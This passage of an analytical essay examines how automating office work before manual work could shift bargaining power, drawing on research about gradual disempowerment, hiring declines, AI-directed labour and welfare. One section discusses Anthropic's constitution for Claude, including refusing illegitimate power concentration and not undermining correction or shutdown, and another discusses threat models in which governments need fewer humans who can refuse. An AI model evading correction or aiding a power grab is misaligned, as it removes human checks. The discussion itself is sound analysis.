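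Binder also doubts that a few tasks reserved for people would hold back production for long. If people still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. This assumes that the freed workers could all learn the remaining task. If they could, the people already doing it would face a lot of competition.

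### Whether high pay brings the machines sooner

Like the clerk with the union contract, well-paid manual workers give an employer more reason to automate. Binder supposes that a $30,000 robot can work day and night, with each hour replacing an hour of labor that costs $30. The robot would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. If a boom tripled the wage to $90, the robot would pay for itself in about two weeks.

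Almost any employer would buy the robot in either case, so the higher wage hardly affects the decision. By David's reasoning about the reaper, such a machine is far past the threshold as soon as it works. High wages would matter more before robots work, because they would attract investment in developing robots and in the factories that build them, much as the loss of the braceros spurred inventors.

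AI gives employers another way to use people's work to automate it. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which every task produces data as a by-product and the data make machines better at that task, so labour "trains its own replacement". A warehouse worker wearing a camera would leave a record of every lift, and a worker following an AI system's step-by-step instructions might leave an even more useful record.

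Farboodi and colleagues find that the low elasticity that gives manual workers leverage in the short run can also help to end it. With an elasticity below 1, cheap office work makes manual work more valuable. But the economy then also needs more of the tasks that machines still do badly, so data on those tasks accumulate until machines can take them over. In the paper's results, wages rise at first and then stagnate. When tasks replace each other easily enough and data from one task do not help with others, machines may instead remain concentrated in the tasks they already do well, and wages can keep growing.

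It might end slowly. If the amount of equipment stays constant, the share of tasks that people do in this model shrinks at an ever slower rate, so many people could keep their jobs for a long time. But by then machines would be able to do those jobs too, and employers would keep people on only because they were cheaper. A worker would still earn a wage, but if she asked for much more, her employer could buy a machine instead.

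## The view that starting with cognitive work weakens people sooner

The AI that makes pipefitters more valuable also replaces tax inspectors, government lawyers, army planners and company accountants. Governments and companies rely on these people to function. On this view, once AI can do their work, powerful organizations will depend much less on everyone else, even if robots can't lay pipes until much later.

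One way to test the arguments for this view is to imagine the opposite order, in which robots dig, build and stand guard while people still do all the cognitive work. If people would lose just as much power in that world, the order doesn't explain the loss.

### Officials who can refuse

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that governments and economies serve people for two reasons. People steer them on purpose, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Governments and companies also need people's work, taxes and cooperation, so they cannot neglect them too badly. The paper suggests that this need may matter more than voting, and that people overlook it because governments have always needed them. It calls the loss of both kinds of influence gradual disempowerment. This could result from many separate decisions to use AI, each sensible at the time,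 without any machine seizing power.

Even a dictator needs people to staff the police, and those people can refuse an order or let someone else overthrow him. Officials also use their own judgement when they apply the law. Kulveit and colleagues point out that rulers may prefer AI for this reason. As long as rulers can control it, it won't take bribes, build its own power base or defy them out of conviction.

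The order in which work is automated determines who can still refuse to cooperate. Suppose a government wants to jail its critics. It needs analysts to read their messages, lawyers to draft the charges, clerks to issue the warrants and police to make the arrests. AI could do the first three jobs before robots can do the fourth, so the government would need the cooperation of far fewer people. Kulveit and colleagues write about AI replacing people in general and do not rest their case on the order. A follow-up post, *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, adds that gradual disempowerment makes coups more likely.

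If physical work were automated first, robots could make arrests, but a clerk could still obstruct them by losing the file. This order isn't obviously safer, because a police officer who refuses to make an arrest stops it immediately, while a government can often work around a slow clerk. Automating cognitive work first removes more of the people who could refuse, but it replaces the armed ones later. People who can refuse may also choose not to, as when soldiers put down the Swing riots in 1830.

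Automation can weaken this kind of check long before AI can run a ministry. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) discusses an Australian system that automatically sent debt notices to people on welfare. The debts were presumed correct unless recipients could prove them wrong, which was nearly impossible for many. The paper argues that a department working by hand would have collapsed under the complaints, whereas the automated system kept ministers from seeing the harm until it was large enough to force a royal commission. Nobody can know how a manual system would have coped. The department also still had human officials, and they did not stop the policy in time.

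One reply is that AI officials could refuse too. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* quotes the constitution that the AI company Anthropic wrote for its model Claude. In that constitution, Anthropic compares Claude to a soldier who might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, and asks Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. Anthropic also allows Claude to act as a "conscientious objector" and stay out of projects it finds morally abhorrent. A ruler might find a staff of such AIs harder to corrupt than people.

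However, Anthropic also asks Claude not to undermine the company's legitimate efforts to correct, retrain or shut down the model. The refusals therefore last only as long as whoever trains the model wants them to. A government that trains its own model can leave them out, but no government can retrain all its human officials overnight.

### How a company could shrink from the bottom

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) expect companies to stop needing people one layer at a time. A large office employer is shaped like a pyramid, with many junior employees at the bottom and a few executives at the top. Every year some juniors get promoted and others leave, so the company hires graduates to replace them.

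Drago and Laine imagine an AI system that does a junior employee's work for $10,000 a year, at least 80% less than the employee costs. Because the system would still make mistakes, most companies would start by hiring fewer graduates rather than firing all their juniors at once. As AI improved, they would stop hiring at the entry level, and a recession or a bad quarter would then give them a reason to lay off their remaining juniors. They would lay off managers next, until only the top executives were left. In the last stage, which Drago and Laine call their most speculative, a few boards would replace the executives as well. Drago and Laine call this process "pyramid replacement".

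A hiring freeze is hard to fight because a graduate who is never hired cannot go on strike, and current employees may see little reason to strike for her. By the time layoffs reach them, the company has learned to manage with fewer people.

Experienced employees may even gain power at first, because the company is training fewer people who could replace them. Drago notes in *AGI and the Corporate Pyramid*, an earlier version of the argument, that a company without juniors eventually has nobody to promote. He expects companies to accept this because they will think AI can soon do the senior jobs too. If AI stopped improving before it could do those jobs, companies that had stopped hiring juniors would be short of experienced people, who would then have a lot of bargaining power.

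Drago and Laine accept that regulation, unions and sceptical managers could slow the process, and that some senior jobs depend on prestige and personal relationships. They expect competition to push most companies through it anyway.

None of this is specific to office work, since a factory that buys robots can also stop hiring. But Drago and Laine make another argument that depends on cognitive work going first. Today an investor with a billion dollars has to find talented people, and may not be able to recognize them. The best of them often care more about their own aims than about her money. If AI can do what they do, she can run as many copies as she can afford. People who start with talent but no wealth would then lose their main route to power.

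Robots that could only dig and lift would not make scientists or company founders less scarce, so the order matters here. But few office workers have ever had this kind of leverage. Most people would feel its loss only indirectly, because fewer outsiders could rise far enough to challenge those already in power.

Office workers' power to stop work might also pass to the companies that supply the AI. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, warns that a few AI companies could cause the equivalent of a national strike by cutting a country off from their models. A farmer who had bought a McCormick reaper could keep using it without the manufacturer's consent, but a company that rents AI to do its accounting loses it if the supplier cuts off access. Carvalho thinks this danger would be much smaller if advanced AI became cheap enough to build and run anywhere.

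### When governments stop living on wages

Drago and Laine also fear that AI could lead governments to neglect their people, as some oil-rich governments do, because revenue would no longer come from taxing work. In 2022, company taxes made up only 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil provides about 30% of government revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. Drago and Laine suggest watching whether other countries start to rely on AI companies for revenue as these two rely on oil.

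The comparison is consistent with different outcomes. Drago and Laine themselves contrast Norway and Oman, where ordinary people gained a lot from oil, with Equatorial Guinea, where most did not.

The order matters to this argument because, in Kording and Marinescu's figures, most American pay goes to people outside manual occupations. A government that taxes pay would therefore lose more revenue at first if AI replaced all of those non-manual workers than if robots replaced all manual workers.

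The outcome then depends on manual pay. In the earlier example of a hundred people, machines raise the cognitive input ninefold and the office workers all move to manual work. If the two kinds of work are hard to substitute (an elasticity of 0.5), people still receive 82% of all income. The government would then get most of its revenue from taxing builders and cleaners, and would have a strong reason to keep them healthy and at work. If the two are easy to substitute (an elasticity of 2), people receive only 32%, and the comparison with oil becomes much more worrying. With full automation, that comparison would apply at any elasticity.

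One proposed remedy is to tax AI before governments lose their reason to look after citizens, as *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues. This could protect people's incomes, but it would do less for their bargaining power. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a government gains economic leverage over its citizens when it hands out money from AI instead of collecting money from them.

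### Working to an AI's instructions

Manual workers may keep their jobs but lose the skills that made them hard to replace. In AI-directed labour, people do physical work by following step-by-step instructions from an AI system. Forethought describes workers who carry cameras and microphones so that AI can watch and advise them as they work. AI could also reorganize whole factories and coordinate people on large projects, changing the plan as the work progresses.

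Forethought expects this stage to come before robots can do most physical work, because it needs only better thinking. It estimates how much more the economy could then produce:

- Workers could become about twice as productive. Studies of output within firms suggest that the best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average one.
- Better organization could triple output, since top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm.
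- The number of manual workers could double as people leave office work.

These multiply to twelve, which Forethought rounds to about ten in a note it calls rough. Some of the gains may overlap, because top firms probably do well partly by hiring better workers and buying better equipment, and AI cannot give every firm both. Even if the estimate is right, output would rise tenfold with twice as many workers, so each worker would produce about five times as much.

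Producing more doesn't necessarily give a worker more leverage. Suppose the worker in the first bargaining example is an electrician. She adds 100 a day, could earn 40 elsewhere and is paid 70. Now suppose that having AI direct her work doubles what she adds, but also lets the firm replace her with a newcomer who costs 40.

| Case | She adds | Newcomer adds | Firm keeps without her | Her wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
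| No AI direction | 100 | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| AI direction, but newcomers can't do the job | 200 | 0 | 0 | 120 |
| Newcomers are three-quarters as productive | 200 | 150 | 110 | 65 |
| Newcomers are just as productive | 200 | 200 | 160 | 40 |

In the last two rows she produces twice as much as before but earns less. Her years of training no longer give her an advantage, because the firm no longer has to wait for someone else to learn the trade.

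The figures in the table depend on newcomers' wages staying low. If employers want so many manual workers that anyone can earn 80 elsewhere, the electrician will earn at least 80, however easy she is to replace. AI direction therefore reduces a skilled worker's individual bargaining power, but manual workers as a group can still do well if there are too few of them to meet demand.

Two researchers at Anthropic, Trenton Bricken and Sholto Douglas, described a bleak version of this future in a 2025 episode of Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?*. Bricken imagined people wearing earphones and glasses while an AI watched through cameras, told them what to do and drew a box around each object they should pick up. He called them "human meat robots". Douglas thought this might last only about a decade, but that the decade would be terrible because people would have lost their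 office jobs and, without robots, there would not yet be enough new housing, medicine or other goods to make up for it.

Patel replied that the average person might be better off, because wages would rise when physical labor was what AI lacked most. The disagreement is partly about what makes a life go well, since someone can earn more and still hate taking orders through an earpiece all day. It also depends on whether workers are scarce enough to keep their pay high after AI has made them interchangeable.

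There is already a small market in which AI hires people. RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, lets AI agents post errands, then choose and pay people to do them. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) lists tasks such as checking whether a shop exists and watering a tree. By the site's own count, more than 776,000 people had signed up. According to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*, the workers are called "meatworkers".

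People seeking work on RentAHuman do not seem to have much bargaining power. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), a reporter tried the site for two days and earned nothing. Landes, in *Rent-a-Human*, mentions a $40 parcel pickup that attracted 30 applicants and still did not get done. But signing up takes minutes, and most businesses do not yet use AI to hire people for errands. The site shows that many people are willing to take instructions from AI, but it is weak evidence of what they could earn if AI depended on them.

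On its page at the start-up investor Y Combinator, RentAHuman predicts that AI will create more work for people. It also says some of its workers collect data for robotics companies. That data could later help automate the same kind of work.

The argument about AI-directed labour depends on the order of automation more clearly than the others do. It requires machines that can plan the work but cannot yet do it. If manual work were automated first, people would give the instructions, and once all work is automated, there are no human workers to instruct.

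### Why there may be nowhere better to go

Many people who left farms moved to work that machines could not do, often for better pay. Carvalho describes this as climbing a cognitive ladder. Machines took over work that needed muscle, which was never a particular human strength compared with other animals, and people moved to jobs that needed intelligence. If AI takes over those jobs too, he writes, there may be no further kind of work for people to move up to.

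Displaced office workers could move into manual jobs, as Drago and Laine expect many to do. But they would compete with the workers already there and lower the pay, as in the earlier example. Some would be too old or unwell for physical work, and most would give up skills they had spent years acquiring. Robots might later take the manual jobs too. *Why I’m Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* argues that nearly everyone could remain employed while the labour market became much worse for workers.

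AI that instructs workers on the job makes crowding more likely, even in trades that normally take years to learn. If an AI could tell a former accountant through an earpiece which wire to connect, she might become an electrician in months. Skilled trades would then be easier for office workers to enter, but the crowding would reduce what those trades offer them.

If manual work were automated first, displaced manual workers could move into office jobs, though they might need a lot of education first. It is hard to say whether office work or manual work is the better fallback without knowing how long each would last. Displaced workers could move into office work for most of the twentieth century. If people are still needed for manual work for another fifty years, today's accountants could be as lucky as the farm workers who found factory jobs in the 1940s. If they are needed for only ten,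 some accountants may have to change careers twice.

*Gradual Disempowerment* includes a chart of the kind of wage collapse that Korinek and Suh modelled. Nottingham, in *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?*, points out that the chart follows only one of Korinek and Suh's scenarios, in which the complexity of useful work has a limit. In another scenario it has no limit, and people keep their share of income, at least initially. The collapse therefore depends on an assumption about which tasks exist, and automating office work first does not by itself cause it.

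Carvalho adds that people may become worse at cognitive work once AI does it. In 2023, Google DeepMind's programming system went from beating about half the participants in coding competitions to beating 85%. A student who hears this has less reason to learn to code. If many students give up, the same system will beat a larger share of the next generation without improving.

This could also weaken employers and governments in bargaining with AI suppliers. A company could go back to human accountants if its AI supplier doubled the price, but not if nobody had trained as an accountant for twenty years. Carvalho's feedback loop is speculative. People have kept playing chess long after computers began to beat them, though most people who study accounting do it for the job.

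Carvalho's most alarming scenario depends less on the order in which work is automated. He argues that elites accepted democracy and the welfare state partly because they needed workers and feared unrest. Even feudal lords needed peasants to grow their food. He imagines a rich family that owns a car factory and converts it to make robots, which then cook, clean and farm for the family alone. The family no longer needs workers or customers, and the government has no sales or wages to tax.

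Carvalho calls the automation of cognitive work the main driving force behind this break, but the family cannot retreat from society until its robots can cook and farm. Until then it needs cooks and farm workers, who can quit. In this form, the argument is mainly about full automation. He also presents the scenario as unlikely but catastrophic.

### Whether people would put up with it

The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Timothy Lee discuss AI-directed labour in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* Cotra asks whether millions of robots could sustain a population of AI systems with the help of only a few thousand unskilled people, who would wear cameras and earpieces and do the tasks the robots could not. Lee thinks it would probably take tens of millions, though he is unsure of the number. Even if a robot does 99% of a job at a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at the mine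 to do the rest.

Lee agrees that AI could run such a society well before robots could do everything, but he hopes people would not put up with it. Given his point about places, they would have some means to refuse. A miner who walks out is hard to replace that day if the nearest other worker is hundreds of kilometres away. If all the miners walked out, the AI could not get any ore out of the mine by planning alone.

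But workers have to organize to stop work together, and that is harder when they are spread over thousands of sites. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) argues that when software manages workers, it splits up what used to be a shared bargaining position. Employers could also bring in replacements, as California's grape growers did, and the replacements would now need less training because their instructions would come through the earpiece.

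Workers could find it harder to know when to refuse if an AI directs their work. JURIST describes someone who wants to track a person's movements. An AI agent could pay one worker to note when somebody leaves a building, another to photograph a house in the afternoon and a third to record which car is parked outside at night. Each errand looks harmless, and no worker sees enough to object. A government could divide up its orders in the same way. The manual workers it still needed would then be a weaker check on its power than officials who can read the whole file.

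The law may give some protection to workers directed by software. According to JURIST, the more exactly the software tells them what to do, the stronger the case for treating them as employees. In 2021, the UK Supreme Court ruled that Uber drivers were entitled to the minimum wage, largely because the company controlled their work tightly. Courts elsewhere have disagreed, including an Amsterdam appeals court in a January 2026 ruling on similar drivers.

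People could also use their votes to limit how employers direct them or to keep human officials in important posts. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal responsibility for AI agents, answers worries about disempowerment by noting that people will still be able to elect representatives and regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues agree that elections may well continue, but they doubt that votes would count for as much if politicians relied on AI to write laws and governments no longer needed voters for anything else.

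## The view that institutions, norms or the end state matter more than the order

Some people think the order of automation matters less than a country's institutions or values, because a strong union, a welfare law or a generous public could protect both accountants and pipefitters, whichever group AI replaced first. Others think the order matters little because machines will eventually do all the work. These people disagree about much else, including whether automating all work would be good.

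### Whether technology or policy weakened workers

The Economic Policy Institute (2026), a Washington research organization, holds that technology mostly affects how fast the economy grows, while policies and institutions determine who gets the gains. In *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers*, two of its economists, Bivens and Zipperer (2024), blame the weak position of American workers on the decline of unions, long periods without a federal minimum wage increase, and governments that tolerated high unemployment. They call technology an "alibi" for these choices.

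Their case rests on how much power employers have over pay. Changing jobs is difficult because a worker may have to find new childcare, switch health insurance and get used to a different commute, so her employer can pay her less than her work is worth without losing her. A range of wages is then possible for the same number of jobs, and a union or a minimum wage law can raise pay without putting anyone out of work. This would explain why studies often find that raising the minimum wage has no significant effect on employment. In a perfectly competitive labour market, by contrast, supply and demand would fix both wages and employment. When a group's pay fell behind, economists would then look for something that had reduced employers' demand for its work, and new technology would be an obvious candidate.

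Bivens and Zipperer point to the late 1990s, when the internet spread and productivity growth jumped, but most workers' pay grew well because unemployment was very low. They add that since 2000 the employment rate has fallen sharply among Americans with a high school education but no college degree, but not as sharply in other rich countries, such as Germany and Britain, which adopted much the same technology.

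These comparisons are good evidence that policy can outweigh technology, but they don't show that technology has little effect. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that automation explains about half of the growth in wage inequality between groups of American workers, which suggests that its effect is substantial.

Bivens and Zipperer's trucking example shows that the same device can help either employers or drivers. Trucking companies first installed electronic recorders to check that drivers took the rest the rules required. The recorders now appeal to employers as a way to pay drivers only for time spent moving cargo. Drivers could use the same recorders to prove that they had spent hours waiting at a port and deserved pay for them. Bivens and Zipperer think that in the 1950s the Teamsters, then a powerful truckers' union, would have kept such recorders out.

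They also argue that governments can prevent mass unemployment by keeping total spending high enough. They cite research in which a 1% rise in one sector's productivity cuts employment there by about 0.1% but creates more jobs elsewhere than it removes, partly because people spend the extra income on other things. This works only while the extra spending pays for work that people still do. If machines could do all work more cheaply, the spending would mostly create demand for more machines. The Economic Policy Institute calls its alarm about AI "pretty low", but accepts that if AI did devalue labour on an unprecedented scale, ownership "has to be redistributed".

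### Choosing what kind of AI to build

In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) put more weight on the technology itself. They call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do, and they argue that governments can influence whether companies build such technology.

Expertise must be both useful and scarce to earn good pay. Air traffic controllers and school crossing guards both prevent collisions, but controllers earn about $145,000 a year and crossing guards around $40,000. Almost any able-bodied adult can learn to be a crossing guard in one to three days, while a controller needs years of training.

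Acemoglu and colleagues sort new technologies into five categories by what they do to expertise:

| Category | Example | Value of workers' expertise | Labour's share of income | Good for workers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting: workers do their existing tasks faster | An electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | Could rise or fall | Little change | Unclear |
| Capital-augmenting: an existing machine improves | A lighter, faster cable stripper | Could rise or fall | Little change | Unclear |
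| Automation: a machine takes over a task | A robot that installs cables | Falls | Falls | No |
| New task-creating: workers need new expertise | Fibre optic cabling | Rises | Rises | Yes |
| Expertise-levelling: less-trained workers can do experts' tasks | A device that reads blood oxygen without a laboratory test | Rises for newcomers, may fall for experts | Could rise or fall | Unclear |

A faster tool may not raise an electrician's pay, because the price of each job could fall by more than her output rises. Acemoglu and colleagues consider new tasks the only category that is clearly good for workers. They report that more than six in ten American workers in 2018 had a job specialty that did not exist in 1940. But new work does not always go to the people who lost the old work. After 1980, automation displaced many factory and clerical workers, while much of the new work was in professional,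 technical and managerial jobs that often required more education.

Their example of aircraft mechanics is a strong argument against focusing on the order. One imaginary AI tool guides untrained people through each repair step by step. Mechanics would then lose pay, like the electrician whom newcomers could replace, even if robots never learned to do the physical work. Another tool suggests tests and completes the paperwork but still requires a trained mechanic, who can now take on harder repairs. AI takes over thinking before handwork in both cases, but only the step-by-step tool makes the mechanic easy to replace.

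Even the more helpful tool could hurt experienced mechanics by letting novices compete with them. Acemoglu and colleagues find a clear gain only with a hypothetical tool that trains aircraft mechanics to maintain spacecraft, where there are almost no existing workers to undercut.

But the airline chooses the tool, and if its mechanics are well paid, it has the same reason to make them replaceable as the employer of the clerk with the union contract has. The direction of technology therefore depends partly on bargaining power. An order of automation that weakens a group of workers also weakens their say over which tools come next.

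It can also be hard to tell which tools are pro-worker. Acemoglu and colleagues describe an AI assistant that helps cleaners, many of them disabled, plan and check their work. They guess that its technology is little different from that of the app Amazon uses to hire, monitor and dismiss delivery drivers, but they call only the assistant potentially pro-worker, because its makers intend it to support workers' independence. In *WTF is pro worker AI*, the economist Joshua Gans complains that he still does not know what the term means after reading their paper. The category of new tasks is fairly clear, but an employer could easily use the cleaners' assistant to control them.

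Acemoglu and colleagues expect AI to work with experts more often than it replaces them, because a tool that makes mistakes can still be useful to an expert but is dangerous on its own. Experts lose some of this protection as AI becomes more reliable.

### Whether anyone can steer it

Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate the whole economy, argues that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone decides. Drago quotes this argument in *Technocalvinism* and replies that societies often leave useful inventions unused. The Aztecs, for example, put wheels on toys but not on carts. He also argues that governments can speed up a technology, as they did by supporting renewable energy for years before it could compete with fossil fuels.

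The energy example is more relevant than the wheel, because today's AI companies compete and can quickly copy a profitable idea. Renewable energy became a competitive alternative, but it is unclear whether a person with an AI assistant can keep up with AI working alone.

Drago thinks this kind of steering has to happen early, because people will pay for AI that helps them stay employed but will have less money for it once AI has replaced enough of them. If he is right, the order matters a lot. Office workers earn most of the pay in the American economy, so replacing them first would remove many of the best customers for tools that help people keep their jobs.

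### Employers who decide before the technology does

*Last Place in the AI-First Economy* (Mateescu, Nguyen and Pinto, 2026), a report for the American research institute Data & Society, also presents the spread of AI as a series of choices, but stresses employers' political power to make them. It describes technology companies funding campaigns against legislators who want to regulate AI, and the Trump administration cutting staff and rules at agencies that protect workers.

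They argue that governments can also create the problems that AI companies then offer to solve. A recent federal law requires many people on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for low-income people, to prove that they work. This gives state agencies millions of extra checks to process, and some are trying to use AI to handle them.

Employers may cut jobs before a technology can do them. Mateescu and colleagues recall that in the 2010s, universities cut staff because they believed online courses would replace professors. The courses went out of fashion, but the jobs did not come back. The order in which workers lose jobs can therefore differ from the order in which machines become able to do them.

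Mateescu and colleagues base their account on published research, press reports and interviews with 21 experts, many connected to workers' organizations. This is a reasonable way to learn how employers use their power, but it cannot measure how much that power matters compared with what AI can do.

### Unions that disappear with the jobs

Even if institutions matter more than technology, the order of automation can affect which institutions survive. The farm bloc outlasted most farm jobs, but the remaining farm owners still had land and money. A union of accountants can do little for its members if employers no longer need accountants.

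Bivens and Zipperer acknowledge a version of this problem. Most of today's unionized American jobs are in places where workers organized decades ago, and few new workplaces unionize. If automation destroys a unionized job, the worker is unlikely to find another unionized one.

Agnolin, Anelli and colleagues (2025), in *Robots Replacing Trade Unions*, found something similar in 15 western European countries between 2002 and 2018. The share of workers in unions fell in regions more exposed to industrial robots. Employment moved from industries with strong unions to industries with weaker ones, and there was no clear sign that workers in the affected industries were leaving their unions. Studies disagree about whether automation has reduced union membership overall, but this finding shows how machines could weaken a union without any change in labour law or in workers' opinions of unions.

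Industrial robots came first to factories, where unions were relatively strong, but AI is reaching different jobs. Mateescu and colleagues cite a Brookings report that found a "stark mismatch" between the American occupations most exposed to generative AI and those in which workers have access to union support. Automating office work first could therefore leave many manual workers' unions intact while replacing people who have no union to bargain for them.

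Laws that cover everyone depend less on the order in which jobs are automated. A minimum wage still protects builders after accountants have lost their jobs. But it doesn't help people no employer wants to hire, and unemployment benefits last only as long as voters and governments are willing to pay for them.

### Whether welfare needs leverage behind it

Mechanize's founders think governments will remain willing to pay. The company makes simulated workplaces in which AI can learn to do people's jobs. Its founding announcement, reproduced in Zvi's *You Better Mechanize*, describes the roughly $18 trillion a year that American workers earn as the company's potential market. Mechanize therefore has an interest in persuading people that full automation will turn out well, though that does not make its argument wrong.

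Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, accept that full automation could push wages below what a person needs to survive. They still expect most people to become much richer, because people can also live on investments, rents and government payments. In developed countries, public social spending, which includes pensions, health care and family benefits, rose from less than 10% of GDP in the early twentieth century to between 15% and 35% in the twenty-first. Barnett and colleagues also think society may come to see adult labour as it now sees child labour. Machines helped families become rich enough to stop sending their children to work, and governments then banned much child labour.

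They calculate that if GDP and tax revenue both grew tenfold, the United States could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay every adult more than $150,000 a year. For about 270 million adults, that would cost roughly $40 trillion a year. They assume that revenue keeps pace with GDP, although much of that revenue now comes from taxes on pay. The government would have to tax the owners of machines far more heavily, and those owners might resist.

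Barnett and colleagues doubt that the rich could stop this. They argue that if the rich had that much power, they would already have abolished progressive taxes and most welfare programmes. But so far the rich have faced a public that could strike as well as vote, so their past failures are weak evidence about a future in which people can only vote.

The other precedents have the same weakness. Children had little bargaining power of their own, but their parents had jobs and, increasingly, votes. Barnett and colleagues also compare humanity's future to Qatar, where migrants make up about 94% of the workforce but most welfare benefits go only to citizens. Qatar shows that people can live well when the economy hardly needs their work. It also shows that people can do nearly all the work without getting a fair share of the income, which counts against the view that being needed is enough. But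 there is no guarantee that most people would be in the citizens' position after full automation. Barnett and colleagues limit their reassurance about the poor to citizens of rich democracies.

### Why Leicht expects slow decay

Leicht calls Mechanize's position "deep utopia" and compares it with two others. On the "thin veneer" view, welfare and democracy exist because ordinary people could otherwise strike or revolt. Once the powerful no longer needed workers, they would have little reason to give people more than a bare living, if that. Leicht holds the "thick veneer" view, that norms and institutions would protect people for some time after full automation but would gradually decay without human leverage to support them.

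He partly agrees with Mechanize. Welfare spending kept growing even as armies became smaller and more dependent on technology, which should have made governments less afraid of their people. He also thinks societies change slowly, so laws and habits would keep welfare going for a while.

But he thinks those habits depend on shared experience. Most people who pay for unemployment benefits also work and can imagine losing their jobs. After full automation, a small group of owners would pay for everyone else without facing the same risk. They might see the rest as freeloaders and cut their support. By then, the people who lost out could not reverse the cuts through strikes or boycotts.

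An optimist could reply that AI will make a decent life so cheap that nobody would bother to cut support. Leicht doubts this because the United States cut its foreign aid agency, USAID, even though aid was a small expense with large reported benefits. The example is only partly convincing because most recipients were foreigners who could not vote in American elections. Still, USAID shows that support can last for decades when recipients have little leverage, and that it can also end quickly. The agency had operated since 1961 before it lost most of its funding within months.

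Deep utopia and slow decay would look much the same in the early years, so a comfortable first decade after full automation would not show which was under way. Leicht concludes that even people who lean towards the optimistic view should act cautiously.

The order of automation could also affect the norms he relies on. If accountants lose their jobs while builders are in demand, a builder may no longer see unemployment benefits as insurance for himself. Alternatively, support for welfare could grow because many educated people would need it for the first time. When cotton pickers lost their work, most other Americans kept theirs, and the pickers got almost no help. But the pickers were poor and many could not vote, which would not be true of former accountants.

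### If machines end up doing everything

If full automation comes, labour's share of income could fall towards zero regardless of which work was automated first. On this view, the order affects only the transition.

In another essay in the *AI & Jobs* series, Leicht divides the process into two phases. At first, AI outperforms people in some fields, but people still have to manage it and do the tasks it cannot. Some workers lose their jobs, but demand for other work grows, much as in earlier waves of automation. The second phase begins when AI can work without human help in those fields and has spread to so many others that displaced workers have too few other jobs to move into. Employers might still hire people to free up computing power for more valuable uses, but they would have less reason to do so as computing became cheaper.

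Leicht guesses that the phases will be about five years apart, because AI will struggle with the physical world and with tasks that are hard to train for, and because voters will resist. That gap is much shorter than the eighty years in Bara's example, and neither number is a firm forecast. But even five years would include at least one American presidential election and two congressional ones.

Decisions made in those years could shape what people can do later. If AI becomes a partisan issue while job losses are still modest, the parties may keep the same positions when much larger changes are needed. Leicht therefore supports ordinary measures such as wage insurance, which replaces part of displaced workers' lost pay, even though such measures would not be enough after full automation. He also worries that early job growth will make people who warned about full automation look wrong just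 when their proposals are most urgent. He wants governments to collect better data on automation, and AI companies to disclose more about how customers use their models, so that the change can be detected in time.

Leicht's phases depend on how much work AI can do, not on whether it starts with office work. But the order would affect who wants change during the earlier phase. Former accountants might campaign for a public share in AI companies while they still have savings and political connections. Builders might have more power to demand one because employers would still need them, but they might see no reason to if their pay had just tripled.

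## What pay, hiring and strikes show so far

If AI is moving bargaining power from office workers to manual workers, employers should be hiring fewer office workers or paying them less, and raising pay to attract manual workers. The American labour market as a whole shows no upheaval. Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). Layoffs are also rare. New claims for unemployment benefits were below 200,000 for two weeks in a row in September, according to Berger's *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)* (2026). But these totals could hide large changes for particular groups.

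### Fewer first jobs in exposed offices

The clearest change is among young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month. It ranks occupations by Eloundou and colleagues' index of exposure to GPT-4 and divides the ranking into fifths.

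Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed fifths of jobs fell by about 11% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. In the other three fifths, it grew by about 10%. For every 100 young people in exposed jobs at the start, there were 89 at the end, but there would have been 110 if their number had grown as fast as in the other jobs. The shortfall was therefore 19%, up from 15% in July 2025.

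Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed fifths grew by about 10%.

Firms are hiring fewer young workers but not dismissing them more often than before. Drago and Laine expected companies to begin replacing office staff this way. These data do not show the later stages they predicted, in which companies lay off juniors and then managers. Their account also implies that experienced employees should gain power for a while, but if they have, it hasn't raised their salaries much. Base pay followed similar trends in more and less exposed jobs, and among people who stayed with the same firm, it grew slightly more slowly in the more exposed ones. However, the records leave out bonuses and company shares, which matter most in well-paid office jobs.

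How people use AI seems to matter for employment, as well as how much they could use it. Anthropic publishes data on whether people ask Claude to do a task for them or to help them with it. Young workers' employment fell in occupations where people mostly delegate tasks to Claude, and was flat or rising in those where people mostly use it as an assistant. This fits Acemoglu and colleagues' argument that a tool's design affects who gains from it, although the two groups of occupations may differ in other ways.

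The 19% figure probably overstates the nationwide change, because ADP's sample has too many large firms and too few restaurants and shops. By 2024, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of jobs had fallen 13 percentage points behind the least exposed fifth in ADP's payroll data. In a large Census Bureau survey, the gap was only 2 points, which is small enough to be chance. In professional, information and financial services, the gaps were similar, at 23 points in the payroll data and 21 in the survey. The evidence is therefore stronger for a decline in entry-level office work than for a decline in exposed jobs of every kind.

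### Interest rates, education and other explanations

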